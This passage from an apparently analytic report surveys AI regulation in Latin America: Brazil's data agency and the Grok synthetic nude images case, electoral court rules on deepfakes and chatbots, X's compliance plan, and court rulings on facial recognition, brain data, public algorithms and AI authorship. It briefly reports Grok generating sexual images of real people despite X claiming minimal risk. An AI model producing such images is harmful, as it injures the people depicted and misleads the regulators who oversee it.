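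The theory's breadth is more worrying. If every recognisable synthetic image is personal data, so is a cartoon of the president. The LGPD exempts purely journalistic and artistic purposes, as well as individuals who act privately and without economic aims, but a company that runs an image generator for profit could not claim its users' exemption. It could probably rely on legitimate interest for harmless pictures, but not if they counted as sensitive data, and the note is unclear on whether they do. One paragraph treats synthetic images as sensitive only when biometric data goes into them, while a later one assumes that sensitive data is involved. Moraes asks in the subtitle of *The Grok case in Brazil* whether synthetic images are now biometric data. If every edited face counted as biometric data, ordinary photo apps would need specific consent from everyone in the picture. The ANPD could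 take a narrower route, because the LGPD also lists data about a person's sex life as sensitive, and that describes a fabricated nude far better than a cartoon.

The theory also applies only to real people. An image of an invented child identifies nobody, so other statutes, not data protection law, must cover it. Inspection staff wrote the note, and neither the agency's directors nor a court has to follow it.

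### A regulator for more than data

The ANPD started work in 2020 as an office of the presidency, with 36 posts and no staff of its own. It became a separate public body in 2022. On 17 September 2025 a provisional measure made it a regulatory agency, with more administrative autonomy and five-year terms for its directors. Congress made the change permanent in February 2026 with Law 15.352.

On the same September day, President Lula signed Law 15.211, the children's online protection law known as the *ECA Digital*, and the government put the ANPD in charge of enforcing it. The law has applied since March 2026. It covers digital products aimed at children and adolescents or that they are likely to use, and requires companies to reduce risks such as sexual exploitation from the design stage. It also has rules on age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising.

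Under the LGPD alone, the ANPD had to show that a chatbot misused personal data. Now it can also act if children are likely to use the chatbot and its design is dangerous to them. Grok's app had an age rating of 12 in the app stores at the time of the January complaints.

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, began its enforcement with pornography sites. TeleSíntese's *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos para verificar controle de acesso* (2026) reports that in June the agency started checking age controls at 18 sites that account for 98% of such traffic in Brazil. By late August it had also suspended live streams on the chat service Discord and was turning to other platforms and AI tools, according to Panho's *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (2026).

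Two larger exercises followed the decrees on platforms' duties, and ANPD scheduled both for August to November 2026. The plan for the first lists eleven companies, including Meta, TikTok, Telegram, Discord and X (ANPD, 2026). The second concerns intimate images made with AI and covers the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Perplexity, along with Apple's and Google's app stores.

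Going through the app stores is a clever part of the second exercise, because Apple and Google have addresses in Brazil, while the makers of apps that digitally undress people in photographs may have no address there or anywhere else. According to the plan (ANPD, 2026), inspectors started from lists of suspect apps from the Justice Ministry and Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that had studied deepfake apps with the Peruvian group Situada. The stores must report how often Brazilians downloaded each app between April and July and who is behind it. The ANPD then aims to question the makers of enough apps to cover 95% of those downloads.

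The ANPD's questionnaires have an obvious weakness, which is that they rely on companies' own answers. The agency asks for short replies, "yes" or "no" where possible, with a brief justification, and it examines safeguards in general rather than individual images. X's claim that Grok's risks were minimal would have seemed acceptable on such a form. The agency found the claim was wrong by uploading a photograph, and the questionnaires will be much more useful if inspectors test the other chatbots the same way. There are signs of a tougher approach. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reports that on 27 November the ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were inspecting platforms' safeguards against AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

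In 2025, the ANPD began a pilot AI sandbox, a supervised trial with three companies on algorithmic transparency. It hopes to use the results as evidence for future rules, and its staff will see working systems from the inside. Because the three companies volunteered, the ANPD will not learn much from them about companies that prefer to avoid scrutiny.

### Can the agency keep up?

The ANPD's figures for 2025 suggest that it was struggling before most of the new work arrived.

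| Measure in 2025 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned inspection topics completed | Over 90% | 67% (six of nine) |
| New rules published from its agenda | 2 | 0 |
| Average length of sanctioning cases | 10% shorter | No case concluded |
| Planned purchases carried out | At least 80% | 35% |
| Staff turnover | Below 35% | 27.6% |

It finished three sanctioning cases in 2023 and six in 2024. Only one case remained open from earlier years, which partly explains the year with no finished cases. But the average case length had grown from 474 to 609 days, against a baseline of 288.

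Most of the ANPD's staff are on loan from other parts of government and can leave. In 2025 the agency ran a competition to hire 213 temporary staff for up to five years, due to start in 2026, and Law 15.352 created 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency is also building an AI centre to train staff and acquire computing infrastructure. Its budget has grown too, but it carried out a third of its planned purchases, so it may take time to spend more.

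Until recently, the ANPD had imposed little in fines. The first, in July 2023, was R$14,400 against a small telemarketing firm. Then on 25 August 2026, ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for mishandling the data of children and adolescents. The case was not about AI, but it shows how the agency can exceed the R$50 million ceiling by fining breaches separately. It fined ByteDance for five breaches, at an average of about R$31 million each. The decision came roughly two years after inspectors set out the facts in a 2024 technical note. ByteDance could still appeal to the agency's directors when the fine was announced, so the announcement did not guarantee payment.

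ByteDance also had to delete the data it had collected unlawfully and follow a compliance plan with stricter default settings for under-16s. The plan governs the company's future conduct, while the fine penalizes its past conduct. Meta's case ended with a plan and no fine for the days when its policy was in force without a proper notice. That was a reasonable way to get a fast result because the breach had lasted less than a week, but it would be a poor precedent for a developer that has trained on people's data for years and offers a plan only when inspectors arrive.

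The ANPD cannot fine public bodies under the LGPD. In June 2026 it referred 21 organisations to its sanctions unit for ignoring instructions to name a data protection officer and open a contact channel for the public. Nineteen were public, including a federal ministry and an electoral court, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). Public bodies that ignore these instructions are unlikely to volunteer much about the algorithms they use.

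The ANPD may also have to defend its authority. It is formally linked to the Justice Ministry, and *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reports fears in the technology industry that a new initiative by that ministry will hollow out the agency's role. This is slightly surprising, since the ANPD has been issuing orders to technology companies, but a single technical regulator is at least more predictable than several rival ones.

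### What Mexico gave up

In Mexico, by contrast, a constitutional amendment in December 2024 abolished the data regulator, INAI, along with several other autonomous bodies, which the government regarded as expensive and redundant. INAI had been autonomous under the Constitution, and the Senate appointed its commissioners. In March 2025 new data protection laws gave its work to the Anti-Corruption and Good Government Ministry, whose head belongs to the president's cabinet.

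On paper, the new private-sector law adds a right to object to automated processing that evaluates people without human involvement and significantly affects them. People now take these objections to a ministry.

This may matter less for foreign AI companies than critics of the reform fear, because a government has few reasons to protect them. Colombia's superintendent is also a presidential appointee, and that office imposed the region's harshest measure against World.

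States are among the biggest users of personal data and have many reasons to protect themselves. In July 2025 Mexico adopted a biometric version of its national identity number, with a photograph and fingerprints. Someone who believes the interior ministry is misusing those records now has to complain to another ministry that answers to the same president. They can still file an amparo, but a judge has no inspectors to examine the database. Chile has created a data protection agency, and the EU considers a regulator's independence when deciding whether personal data may flow freely to a country.

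## How do Brazil's electoral courts regulate AI in campaigns?

Brazil has no general AI law, but it has had detailed rules on AI in election campaigns since February 2024. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organises elections and judges disputes about them, wrote the rules and tightened them in March 2026, seven months before the general election. During campaigns, the TSE's rules take priority over the general rules on platform liability.

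### Why a court can write the rules

Brazil has a separate system of electoral courts, with local judges, a regional court in each state and the TSE at the top. Congress gave the TSE the power to make rules for elections. Under Article 105 of the 1997 Elections Law, the TSE must issue the instructions needed to carry out the law by 5 March of each election year. Article 57-J requires it to adapt the rules on internet campaigning to current technology. The resulting resolutions bind candidates, parties and platforms. The AI rules are amendments to the 2019 resolution on campaign advertising.

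Electoral judges also have what Brazilian lawyers call police power. They can order the removal of unlawful campaign material without waiting for a complaint, but they cannot open a case on their own initiative to fine the person responsible.

The TSE can respond to new technology closer to an election than Congress can. Under the Constitution, a statute that changes the electoral process does not apply to an election held within a year of its taking effect, so Congress would have had to act by early October 2025. The TSE, which in theory only implements existing law, could wait until March. It received 326 suggestions on the advertising rules, held a public hearing, and published a table, *Contribuições SRE*, explaining why it accepted or refused proposals. The seven justices approved the text unanimously on 2 March.

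### Labels and the deepfake ban

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) sets the basic rules. Article 9-B lets campaigns use AI-generated images, audio and video if they tell the public that the content is synthetic and name the technology used. The notice must appear at the start of a recording, in a watermark on a still image, and on every page of a leaflet. Campaigns need not label improvements to picture or sound quality, logos, or the customary montage that puts a candidate and an ally in one photograph. They may use chatbots and avatars to talk to voters but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

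Article 9-C bans fabricated content that spreads plainly false facts and could upset the balance of the election. It also bans deepfakes, which it defines broadly as synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to harm or favour a candidacy. Consent is no defence, so on a literal reading candidates cannot use clones of their own voices. The penalty is loss of the candidate's registration or, after the election, loss of office. Judges can also impose a fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 under the Elections Law.

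Platforms must act against false claims that threaten the integrity of the election, and in election years they must assess how their own services affect that integrity. Under Article 9-E, they share liability if they do not immediately remove certain content during the election period, including hate speech, unlabelled AI content and false claims about vote counting. If a platform sold an advert containing a false claim that threatens the election's integrity, the TSE can make it run a correction free of charge with the same reach.

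### Fake endorsements from the 2024 elections

The ban's first test was the municipal elections of October 2024. A candidate for mayor of Fortaleza posted a TikTok video with AI-altered images and voices of international public figures, who seemed to support him. A judge fined him R$15,000, the regional court cancelled the fine, and a TSE justice reinstated it. In a case from São Paulo state, a video appeared to show Donald Trump backing a local coalition's candidate. Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine over the video in 2025.

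The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) treats the deepfake ban as objective, which means that a campaign breaks it by using a synthetic video, whatever its intentions. Judges can decide cases quickly because they don't have to work out whether voters believed, for example, that foreign leaders had taken an interest in Fortaleza's mayoral race, but the rule leaves little room for videos that are obviously jokes.

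In both cases the sanction was a fine, not loss of the candidacy. A fine seems proportionate for a fake endorsement, though R$15,000 is little for a serious campaign in a city of more than two million people.

### What the TSE added in 2026

The amendments in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) deal with the last days of a campaign, chatbots, proof and the duties of platforms.

From 72 hours before voting ends until 24 hours after, Article 9-B now forbids anyone to publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is labeled. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, an analysis by three digital rights groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) presume that the TSE had in mind a fake video that circulated hours before Buenos Aires's 2025 legislative election. It showed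 former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's candidate and telling people to vote for a rival. A correction could hardly have reached everyone who saw the video before they voted.

**Chatbots.** Article 28 bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when a user asks. Their systems may not give opinions on candidates, recommend a vote, or favour anyone directly or indirectly. They also may not create sexual images of candidates, or produce campaign adverts that amount to political violence against women. Boselli and colleagues welcome these limits, partly because voters receive a chatbot's answers in private, so nobody else can spot a mistake. They cite a survey by Aláfia Lab, one of the three groups, in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information.

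Companies can easily program a chatbot to refuse to answer "who should I vote for?", but it is less clear what the chatbot should do when a voter asks which candidates want to cut fuel taxes, because a correct list might count as "prioritising" the people on it. A cautious company will probably make its chatbot refuse that question too, so the voter won't get a useful answer.

Under Article 9-I, a judge may reverse the burden of proof when the complainant would find it excessively hard to show that content is manipulated. The person who posted the content must then show how and at which stages they used AI, and that the information is true. The electoral courts may sign agreements with universities to obtain expert examiners.

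Platforms that know of a removal order must also take down posts that are "substantially equivalent" to the banned one, without a new order. This goes further than the Supreme Court's general rule on identical copies, but platforms have to judge what counts as equivalent. Platforms must also give candidates and parties a dedicated complaints channel, and those that sell political adverts must include a field where advertisers declare the use of AI.

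In a separate resolution on electoral offences, TSE (2026) classed unlawful synthetic content as misuse of the media and, depending on the circumstances, as abuse of political and economic power.

### Compliance plans

Article 125-B requires platforms to write a plan showing how they will meet each duty, with deadlines and measurable indicators. Boselli and colleagues pointed out in March that the article did not clearly require companies to publish the plans and seemed to apply only to companies that sell political advertising.

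The TSE's president fixed both problems in an ordinance of 27 July (TSE, 2026). It requires a plan from any service with more than five million monthly users in Brazil that carries political content or lets users generate synthetic content, whether or not the service sells political adverts. Non-profit encyclopedias, email and closed video meetings are exempt. Companies must publish a description of each measure and its overall results, but may share technical evidence only with the TSE's staff. Companies' own statements are not enough to prove compliance, and the TSE can order an independent audit.

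Companies had to file their plans by 16 August, the day the official campaign began. The TSE would tell a company that missed the deadline to file within five working days, and would publicly list it as a defaulter until it did. The TSE could also demand the information directly, and would bar the company from selling political adverts until the TSE had approved the late plan. The advert ban should worry companies that earn money from campaigns, but it would not affect X, which does not accept political adverts in Brazil.

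### What X promised for Grok

X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers both the social network X and its chatbot, Grok. X Brasil, the local subsidiary, says it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how either works, because X Corp. runs the network and another company, SpaceXAI, runs Grok. It commits to cooperating with both companies.

| Duty | What X undertook |
|---|---|
| No recommending or favouring candidates | SpaceXAI "is implementing" safeguards that reduce the risk |
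| No sexual images of candidates | Safeguards that help to block such images of real people |
| Tests of the safeguards before and during the campaign | Tests before each release of the model; no campaign schedule |
| Labels | An automatic "Made with AI" label on media that X users make with Grok; detection of some other tools' watermarks |
| 72-hour ban | Temporary limits on Grok's creation of candidates' media; top priority for reports of AI content |
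| Impact assessment | Twelve risks, all "low" or "negligible" after X's controls |
| No irregular paid adverts | At most 50 in the election cycle, with 80% caught before users report them |

The resolution forbids chatbots from favouring a candidate, but X offers only to reduce the risk that Grok will do so. X can't promise full compliance, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write. It could, however, have committed to a maximum failure rate on a fixed set of questions, as it did with adverts. The plan also gives no date by which the unfinished safeguards would work, though X filed it in August for a vote on 4 October.

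X says its protections against sexual images are long established, but Grok's safeguards failed the ANPD's tests in January.

X's section on the 72-hour ban lacks detail. The ordinance required an automatic trigger and a backup procedure with a maximum time for switching features off by hand, but X describes neither. Its limits on Grok cover candidates but not the other public figures the ban protects. X relies mainly on people's reports to catch synthetic videos that users upload from elsewhere.

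X rated election deepfakes as a high risk, with a score of four for both probability and severity, then reduced the rating to low after accounting for its controls. It lists four indicators of whether those controls work, including median case-handling time, but omits the baselines and numerical targets the ordinance required.

The most concrete measure affects all of a candidate's posts, not only AI-generated ones. From 14 August until the runoff, X removed candidates' official accounts from its "For You" recommendations, except for users who already followed them. It published the filter's code so outsiders could check the rule. The filter stops X's algorithm from promoting one candidate over another, although it presumably hurts newcomers with few followers more than famous politicians. It does not cover supporters' accounts, which can spread a deepfake just as well.

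### The October 2026 elections

By 22 October, three days before the runoff between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro, the TSE had registered a record 804 actions. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) names deepfakes and the campaigns' WhatsApp channels as the court's main challenges. The total covers many kinds of dispute, not just deepfakes, and campaigns sometimes sue each other for tactical reasons. It leaves out disputes over governors and members of Congress, which regional courts hear.

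The TSE also relied on voluntary cooperation. In July TSE (2026) announced agreements with the platforms, a practice that IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026) traces through the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections. In August TSE (2026) announced an agreement with ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, for a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and electoral authorities. Such a list takes little effort and can prevent fakes from being made, but a forger can use another company's tool or a free one.

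Better figures should be available by 19 December, the deadline for platforms to report how they carried out their plans, including how much content they removed on their own initiative in each category. X's report should include its median handling time. The public will learn less about chatbots, because the ordinance keeps the detailed results of tests on their safeguards confidential and exempts them from the final report. Universities or journalists could fill that gap cheaply by asking each chatbot the same few hundred questions and publishing the answers.

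### Is one court doing too many jobs?

The TSE writes the rules, orders removals under them and hears the appeals. Much of this power now rests with Justice Kassio Nunes Marques, who drafted the March amendments and, as the TSE's president, signed the July ordinance. He also decides whether to approve each company's plan and whether the company may withhold information.

Article 105 of the Elections Law bars the TSE from restricting rights or creating penalties that the law does not contain. No statute mentions chatbots, so an AI company could argue that the ban on recommendations violates Article 105. The TSE could reasonably reply that the Elections Law already forbids campaign advertising on companies' websites, even free of charge, and that a company's chatbot telling people how to vote is similar. The threat to strip politicians of office over a deepfake is easier to challenge, because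 electoral law normally reserves that penalty for grave abuses.

The Supreme Court upheld the TSE's rule-making power in 2023, which settles the legal question for now, but its review was not very independent because three of the TSE's seven justices also sit on the Supreme Court. Nunes Marques and Mendonça both dissented from the Supreme Court's 2025 platform ruling but voted for stricter duties in elections. Their positions are compatible because Congress expressly asked the TSE to regulate internet campaigning but never asked the Supreme Court to rewrite the Marco Civil.

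Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the amendments were not meant to threaten and punish candidates, and pointed to new freedoms for campaigning in streets and squares. *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026) reports a more practical defence from Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques, who argues that generative AI has made the electoral courts' task harder and calls for preventive mechanisms. His argument is convincing for the final days of a campaign, when a penalty imposed after the vote cannot undo the damage, but less so for a labelled cartoon posted in August.

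### Satire and the meaning of "deepfake"

Boselli and colleagues report that electoral judges disagree about what counts as a deepfake. Some read the definition literally and treat any synthetic video of a person used for or against a candidate as illegal. Others require the content to look real. The 2026 amendments did not change the definition's wording.

Read literally, the rules prohibit a labelled animation of a candidate as a superhero just as they prohibit a forged confession, which leaves few videos for the detailed labelling rules to cover. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, Coura, Liz and Gomes criticised the pre-amendment text for treating similar cases inconsistently. They argue that the old distinction between deepfakes and other AI content no longer works because generative AI can now produce from scratch what once required altering a real video.

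The new 72-hour ban gives judges a reason to prefer the narrower reading. Under the broader one, Boselli and colleagues observe, the new ban would forbid content that is already illegal all year. The overlap would be only partial, because the deepfake ban covers just audio and video, while the 72-hour ban also covers still images. Still, the TSE is unlikely to have written "even if labelled" into a rule for the last three days if it thought labelled videos of candidates were always unlawful.

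### Mistakes under time pressure

Some critics think the system is too slow. An expert quoted by Correio Braziliense (2026) says falsehoods often spread faster than institutions can respond and wants closer technical cooperation with platforms. The TSE takes reports from the public through the Pardal app.

Faster decisions will produce more errors, and reversing the burden of proof increases that danger. Suppose a voter shares a genuine recording of a mayor accepting a bribe, and the mayor's lawyers call it a deepfake. If the judge reverses the burden, the voter has to prove the recording is real. The person who made it might have the original file, but someone who received it on WhatsApp has no such proof. Boselli and colleagues warn that campaigns could use the rule this way against true content, and that automatic detectors are too unreliable to settle the question alone. The rule requires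 judges to give reasons, and a sensible judge would refuse to reverse the burden against a person who only shared a recording.

Platforms also have reason to err on the side of removal, since they share liability for what they leave up. The 2026 rules require them to explain removals and allow appeals, but only for certain kinds of paid political content, a scope Boselli and colleagues find too narrow. Someone whose post in those categories is removed can also ask a judge to restore it, but must show that it was lawful. If the platform removes the post on the Friday before a Sunday election, a ruling the following week will come too late to affect the vote.

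## What have courts ruled about facial recognition, brain data, public algorithms and AI-made works?

Brazil's electoral judges apply rules that mention AI by name, but most other judges in the region have had to decide AI disputes under older laws on privacy, consumer protection, public information or copyright. Their best-known cases concern police cameras in Buenos Aires, advertising cameras in São Paulo's metro, a headset that records brain signals, a pandemic app, an AI-made avatar and a newspaper's articles.

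### The fugitive search in Buenos Aires

In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires connected facial recognition software to its street cameras. The Fugitive Facial Recognition System, or SRFP, compared the faces of passers-by with photographs of people on CONARC, the national list of people with outstanding warrants. The photographs came from RENAPER, the national identity registry. According to *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026), the head of the city government presented the system with a promise that it would look only for fugitives. The city's rules also limited the system to fugitives and barred the police from adding anyone else without a court order.

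ODIA, a digital rights group, filed a collective amparo in 2020. Two residents and CELS, a human rights organisation, joined the case. They argued that the cameras analysed everyone's face without consent, that the city had never studied their effect on privacy, and that mistakes were putting innocent people in police custody. The city replied that the claimants had suffered no specific injury, that judges should not second-guess security policy, and that the errors came from the courts that supplied the warrants.

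The system made serious errors. Guillermo Ibarrola spent almost a week in detention in 2019 because a fugitive had the same name, according to Brodersen (2025) in the Clarín article *Reconocimiento facial*. CELS cited a city document from that year showing that 141 people were detained by mistake and 1,648 were handed over to the courts, or about one mistake for every twelve people handed over. The city said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the software in September 2019. ODIA's estimate that the system was right only 54% of the time is less reliable because it combines figures from different dates and counts every alert that did not lead to an arrest as an error, although the police may have failed to catch some people the system correctly identified.

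Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the SRFP on 11 April 2022 and sent the airport police to seize its data for experts to examine. In July the city's top court sided with the city and removed Gallardo from the case, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022). Judge Elena Liberatori took over and based her ruling on the evidence Gallardo had obtained.

Her judgment of 7 September 2022, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA* (2022), compares the number of wanted people with the number the city looked up. CONARC held about 40,000 records, but between April 2019 and March 2022 the city's security ministry asked RENAPER for biometric data 9,900,282 times. Repeated checks on the same fugitives don't explain the total, because the experts' analysis found that the requests up to December 2021 concerned 7,087,359 different identity numbers, equal to about 15% of Argentina's population.

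This does not mean that the cameras were searching for seven million people, since the search engine held only 40,689 records. The ministry's agreement with RENAPER also covered general crime prevention and investigation, so some requests may have come from other police work. Liberatori still treated all the requests as evidence against the SRFP.

The system also included people who were not on CONARC, which is more direct evidence against it. Liberatori put their number at 15,459, but that is probably too high. She combined 7,414 people from a file used to update the system with 8,045 from the search engine's own table, and the same person could appear in both. Some may also have been on CONARC until a court lifted their warrant. Even so, 8,045 people would be a fifth of everyone the software was looking for.

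Officials had told the court that the process was automatic and left no room for discretion, but the experts found signs that somebody had loaded records by hand, including 84 marked "INTERPOL", some with photographs bearing the watermark of Peru's identity registry. Someone had also permanently deleted 356 records, so nobody can establish why the system was searching for those people. Seventeen accounts had administrator powers, and the judge could not link them to named individuals. The minister said the city had switched the system off in April 2020, but the logs record occasional use until 12 December.

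Liberatori ruled that the resolution launching the SRFP was unconstitutional because the city had started the system without the legal safeguards for people's rights. She annulled everything the ministry had done in the system without a verifiable court order. The city could restart it only once two oversight bodies, a special committee of the city legislature and the ombudsman, were in place and working.

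Both sides appealed. On 28 April 2023 the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC (2023), the city's appeal court for administrative cases, upheld the ruling and added two conditions CELS had asked for in some form. Before any restart, someone must test whether the software affects people differently according to their personal characteristics, and the city must explain the system to residents through neighbourhood security forums. The city had told the court that it only licensed the software and that the developer would not reveal the source code. Testers can still check for bias without the code by running photographs of volunteers of different ages, sexes and skin tones through the software and counting the mistakes.

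The appeal judges refused to ban the system altogether. The two residents had asked what the last military dictatorship would have done with such a tool. The judges called this argument unfortunate and hypothetical, since elected bodies had adopted the system. They also thought a total ban was premature because the system had never run with all its safeguards. Their reply is only partly convincing, because an elected government had also ignored the safeguards, and cameras and databases can outlast the government that bought them.

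In February 2024 a court kept Buenos Aires' facial recognition system suspended because the parties had not agreed how to audit the technology. It told the city and the groups ODIA, CELS and Vía Libre to work out an institutional framework and a budget, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The system was still off when Amnistía Internacional's *Estado de vigilancia* appeared in August 2026.

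Meanwhile the city has bought more cameras, drones and devices for patrol cars, and refuses to say where they are, citing public security. The Buenos Aires ruling does not cover facial recognition by other Argentine authorities. Brodersen's article lists active systems at the federal level and in Tigre and Salta, and new projects in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. The national security ministry has bought a licence from Clearview AI, an American company that built its face database from photographs collected on the internet, and has adopted a protocol for running facial recognition on recorded images.

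### Cameras that measured passengers' reactions

ViaQuatro, the private company that runs Line 4 of São Paulo's metro, installed interactive doors in some stations in 2018. The doors showed adverts while cameras estimated the demographics and emotional reactions of the people in front of them. The consumer organisation Idec brought a public civil action seeking compensation. According to the first-instance judgment from the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, which lists seven stations, Idec also requested an urgent order to stop, with a fine of R$50,000 a day for disobedience.

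Unlike the Buenos Aires police, ViaQuatro did not match faces against a list of names. Its software only detected passengers' faces and guessed something about them, so the court had to decide whether this required consent when nobody was trying to identify them. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022), the court required users' consent for any facial recognition or facial detection software and ordered ViaQuatro to stop using the technology. It granted only part of what Idec had asked for.

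It was important to include detection, because a rule that covered only recognition would let an advertiser read every passenger's mood as long as it did not learn their names. The rule also makes this kind of advertising close to impossible in a metro station, because it requires consent, which a company can't realistically collect from people hurrying to a train. Bill 2338 would be more permissive, because it classifies emotion-inferring software as high-risk instead of banning it.

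ViaQuatro appealed and lost. Idec (2023) reported that on 10 May 2023 the appeal court raised the original sum fivefold to R$500,000, after appeals by Idec, the public defenders and the prosecutors. Idec calls this a fine, although it had asked for compensation, which in a public civil action would not go to the passengers whose faces the cameras read. The order to stop mattered more than the money, because R$500,000 is a modest price for an advertising experiment by a company with hundreds of thousands of passengers a day.

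In a separate São Paulo case, Judge Cynthia Thomé of the same court ordered a halt in March 2022 to facial recognition in a new security camera system (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2022). Civil society groups had sued the state's own metro company, calling the system illegal and disproportionate. They feared that the company would connect it to other surveillance networks without passengers' consent. Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in São Paulo metro* reports those arguments but wrongly names ViaQuatro as the system's operator.

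### A former senator's brain data

In October 2021, Chile amended the article of its constitution on life and physical and mental integrity. The article now requires technological development to serve people, and requires Congress to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it in particular. Senator Guido Girardi, the amendment's main promoter, brought the first case to test it after he left the Senate.

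Girardi bought an Insight, a headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical signals through sensors on the scalp. Its software stores the recordings in Emotiv's cloud and estimates things such as concentration and stress. Girardi declined to pay for the professional version and recorded his brain activity with the free licence, which did not let him export or import his own recordings, according to a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, SCJN's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025).

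He filed an *acción de protección*, Chile's version of amparo, and argued that Emotiv did not adequately protect the privacy of users' brain information. He relied on the constitutional guarantees of mental integrity, private life, freedom of conscience and property. Emotiv answered that he had accepted its terms and that it used research data only in anonymous form. The Santiago appeal court rejected his claim in May 2023.

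On 9 August 2023 the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023) reversed that decision. It cited the amendment and reasoned that the state should examine this kind of technology before companies sell it. Emotiv had sold the Insight in Chile without all the relevant authorisations or a customs certificate, and the health authority had never evaluated it. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and referred the device to the Public Health Institute and the customs authority to assess under their own powers.

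The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Court relied heavily on the headset's missing permits and might have reached a similar result for any unapproved medical device. It did not ban the headset, award damages or define what a company may do with brain data. Commentators still often present the ruling as the world's first judgment on "neurorights", and Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) devote an article to it in a psychology journal. The amendment leaves the details to Congress. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical study of the reform and the judgment by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, describes the neurorights bill as still pending.

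Examining products before sale is still useful for AI accountability, because the health institute can refuse to authorise a device before it hurts anyone. However, this review would not cover ordinary apps that infer a user's mood from typing or voice, because they do not need a health permit.

### The code of a pandemic app

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Colombian government offered CoronApp, an app that collected users' health information and gave them advice. Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía asked to see its source code, the instructions that determine what an app does. The authorities refused, and Upegui filed a tutela against the National Digital Agency, the National Health Institute and the Health Ministry.

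A three-judge panel of Colombia's Constitutional Court decided the case on 26 February 2025 in *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025). The question was whether a state body may keep code secret by citing security or privacy. Under the 2014 transparency law, a body that withholds information must prove the harm that disclosure would cause. The authorities had not done so, and the court held that they had violated the right of access to public information and prevented Upegui and the public from adequately scrutinising the app.

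The Court ordered the authorities to disclose the code. It found that disclosure would not compromise information security or users' personal data, according to *Algorithmic transparency*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure. This makes sense because a well-built app's code shows how it handles data without containing anyone's records.

The Corte Constitucional set a principle of "maximum disclosure" for the state's automated decision systems generally. The information that public bodies release, whether on their own initiative or on request, must let people examine how a system performs. National security and trade secrets can still limit disclosure, but the court requires a case-by-case search for the measure that discloses the most without disproportionate damage to other rights. A ministry therefore can't refuse a request just by citing trade secrets.

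By then the emergency that justified CoronApp was long over. For Upegui, the ruling came years too late to affect how the government used the app, so it matters mostly for what it requires of other systems.

The Court's fourth order dealt with those. It led the inspector general, who disciplines public officials, and the ombudsman to issue a joint directive on 30 September 2025, *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (Procuraduría General de la Nación y Defensoría del Pueblo, 2025). The directive covers everybody bound by the transparency law. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, these bodies must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use, and their contractors must follow the directive too. This closes a gap that the Buenos Aires case exposed, where the city could say that the code belonged to somebody else.

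The directive is weaker on requests for code. According to Cuatrecasas, a body may respond by either supplying the code or explaining it. An explanation is more useful to most people, but it comes from the body under scrutiny, and an independent programmer cannot check it without the code. If agencies routinely choose to explain, they will disclose little of what the Court wanted opened.

Source code is also the wrong thing to ask for in many AI cases. A conventional app's code contains its rules, but a machine learning model's behaviour comes from its training data and the millions or billions of numbers that training produces. The code that runs the model may be only a few pages long and reveal little. To examine how a model scores welfare claimants, an outsider would need test results or access to run cases through it. The Court's wording about examining performance is broad enough to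 cover both, but somebody will probably have to bring another tutela to establish that.

### An avatar without an author

In Mexico the dispute was about who owns what an AI system makes. Gerald García Báez applied to INDAUTOR, the copyright office, to register a picture, "Virtual Avatar: Gerald García Báez". The office treated AI as outside the scope of copyright and asked him what part of the work was his own, by type and percentage, according to SCJN's *Amparo Directo 6/2025* (2025), a document from the Mexican Supreme Court's case file. INDAUTOR then refused to register the avatar. García lost before the federal administrative court and challenged that judgment through a direct amparo, the type of amparo used against final rulings.

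The Supreme Court's Second Chamber ruled unanimously against García in mid-2025. Hooper, Pliego and Guerrero (2025), in *Comentario a la sentencia dictada en el Amparo Directo 6/2025*, date the ruling's publication to 28 August and consider it the first in Mexico to address clearly whether AI-generated content can be registered. The Chamber held that the copyright law reserves authorship to human beings, so something an algorithm generated alone has no author and cannot be registered. It also rejected García's arguments from international treaties and his challenge to the law's constitutionality.

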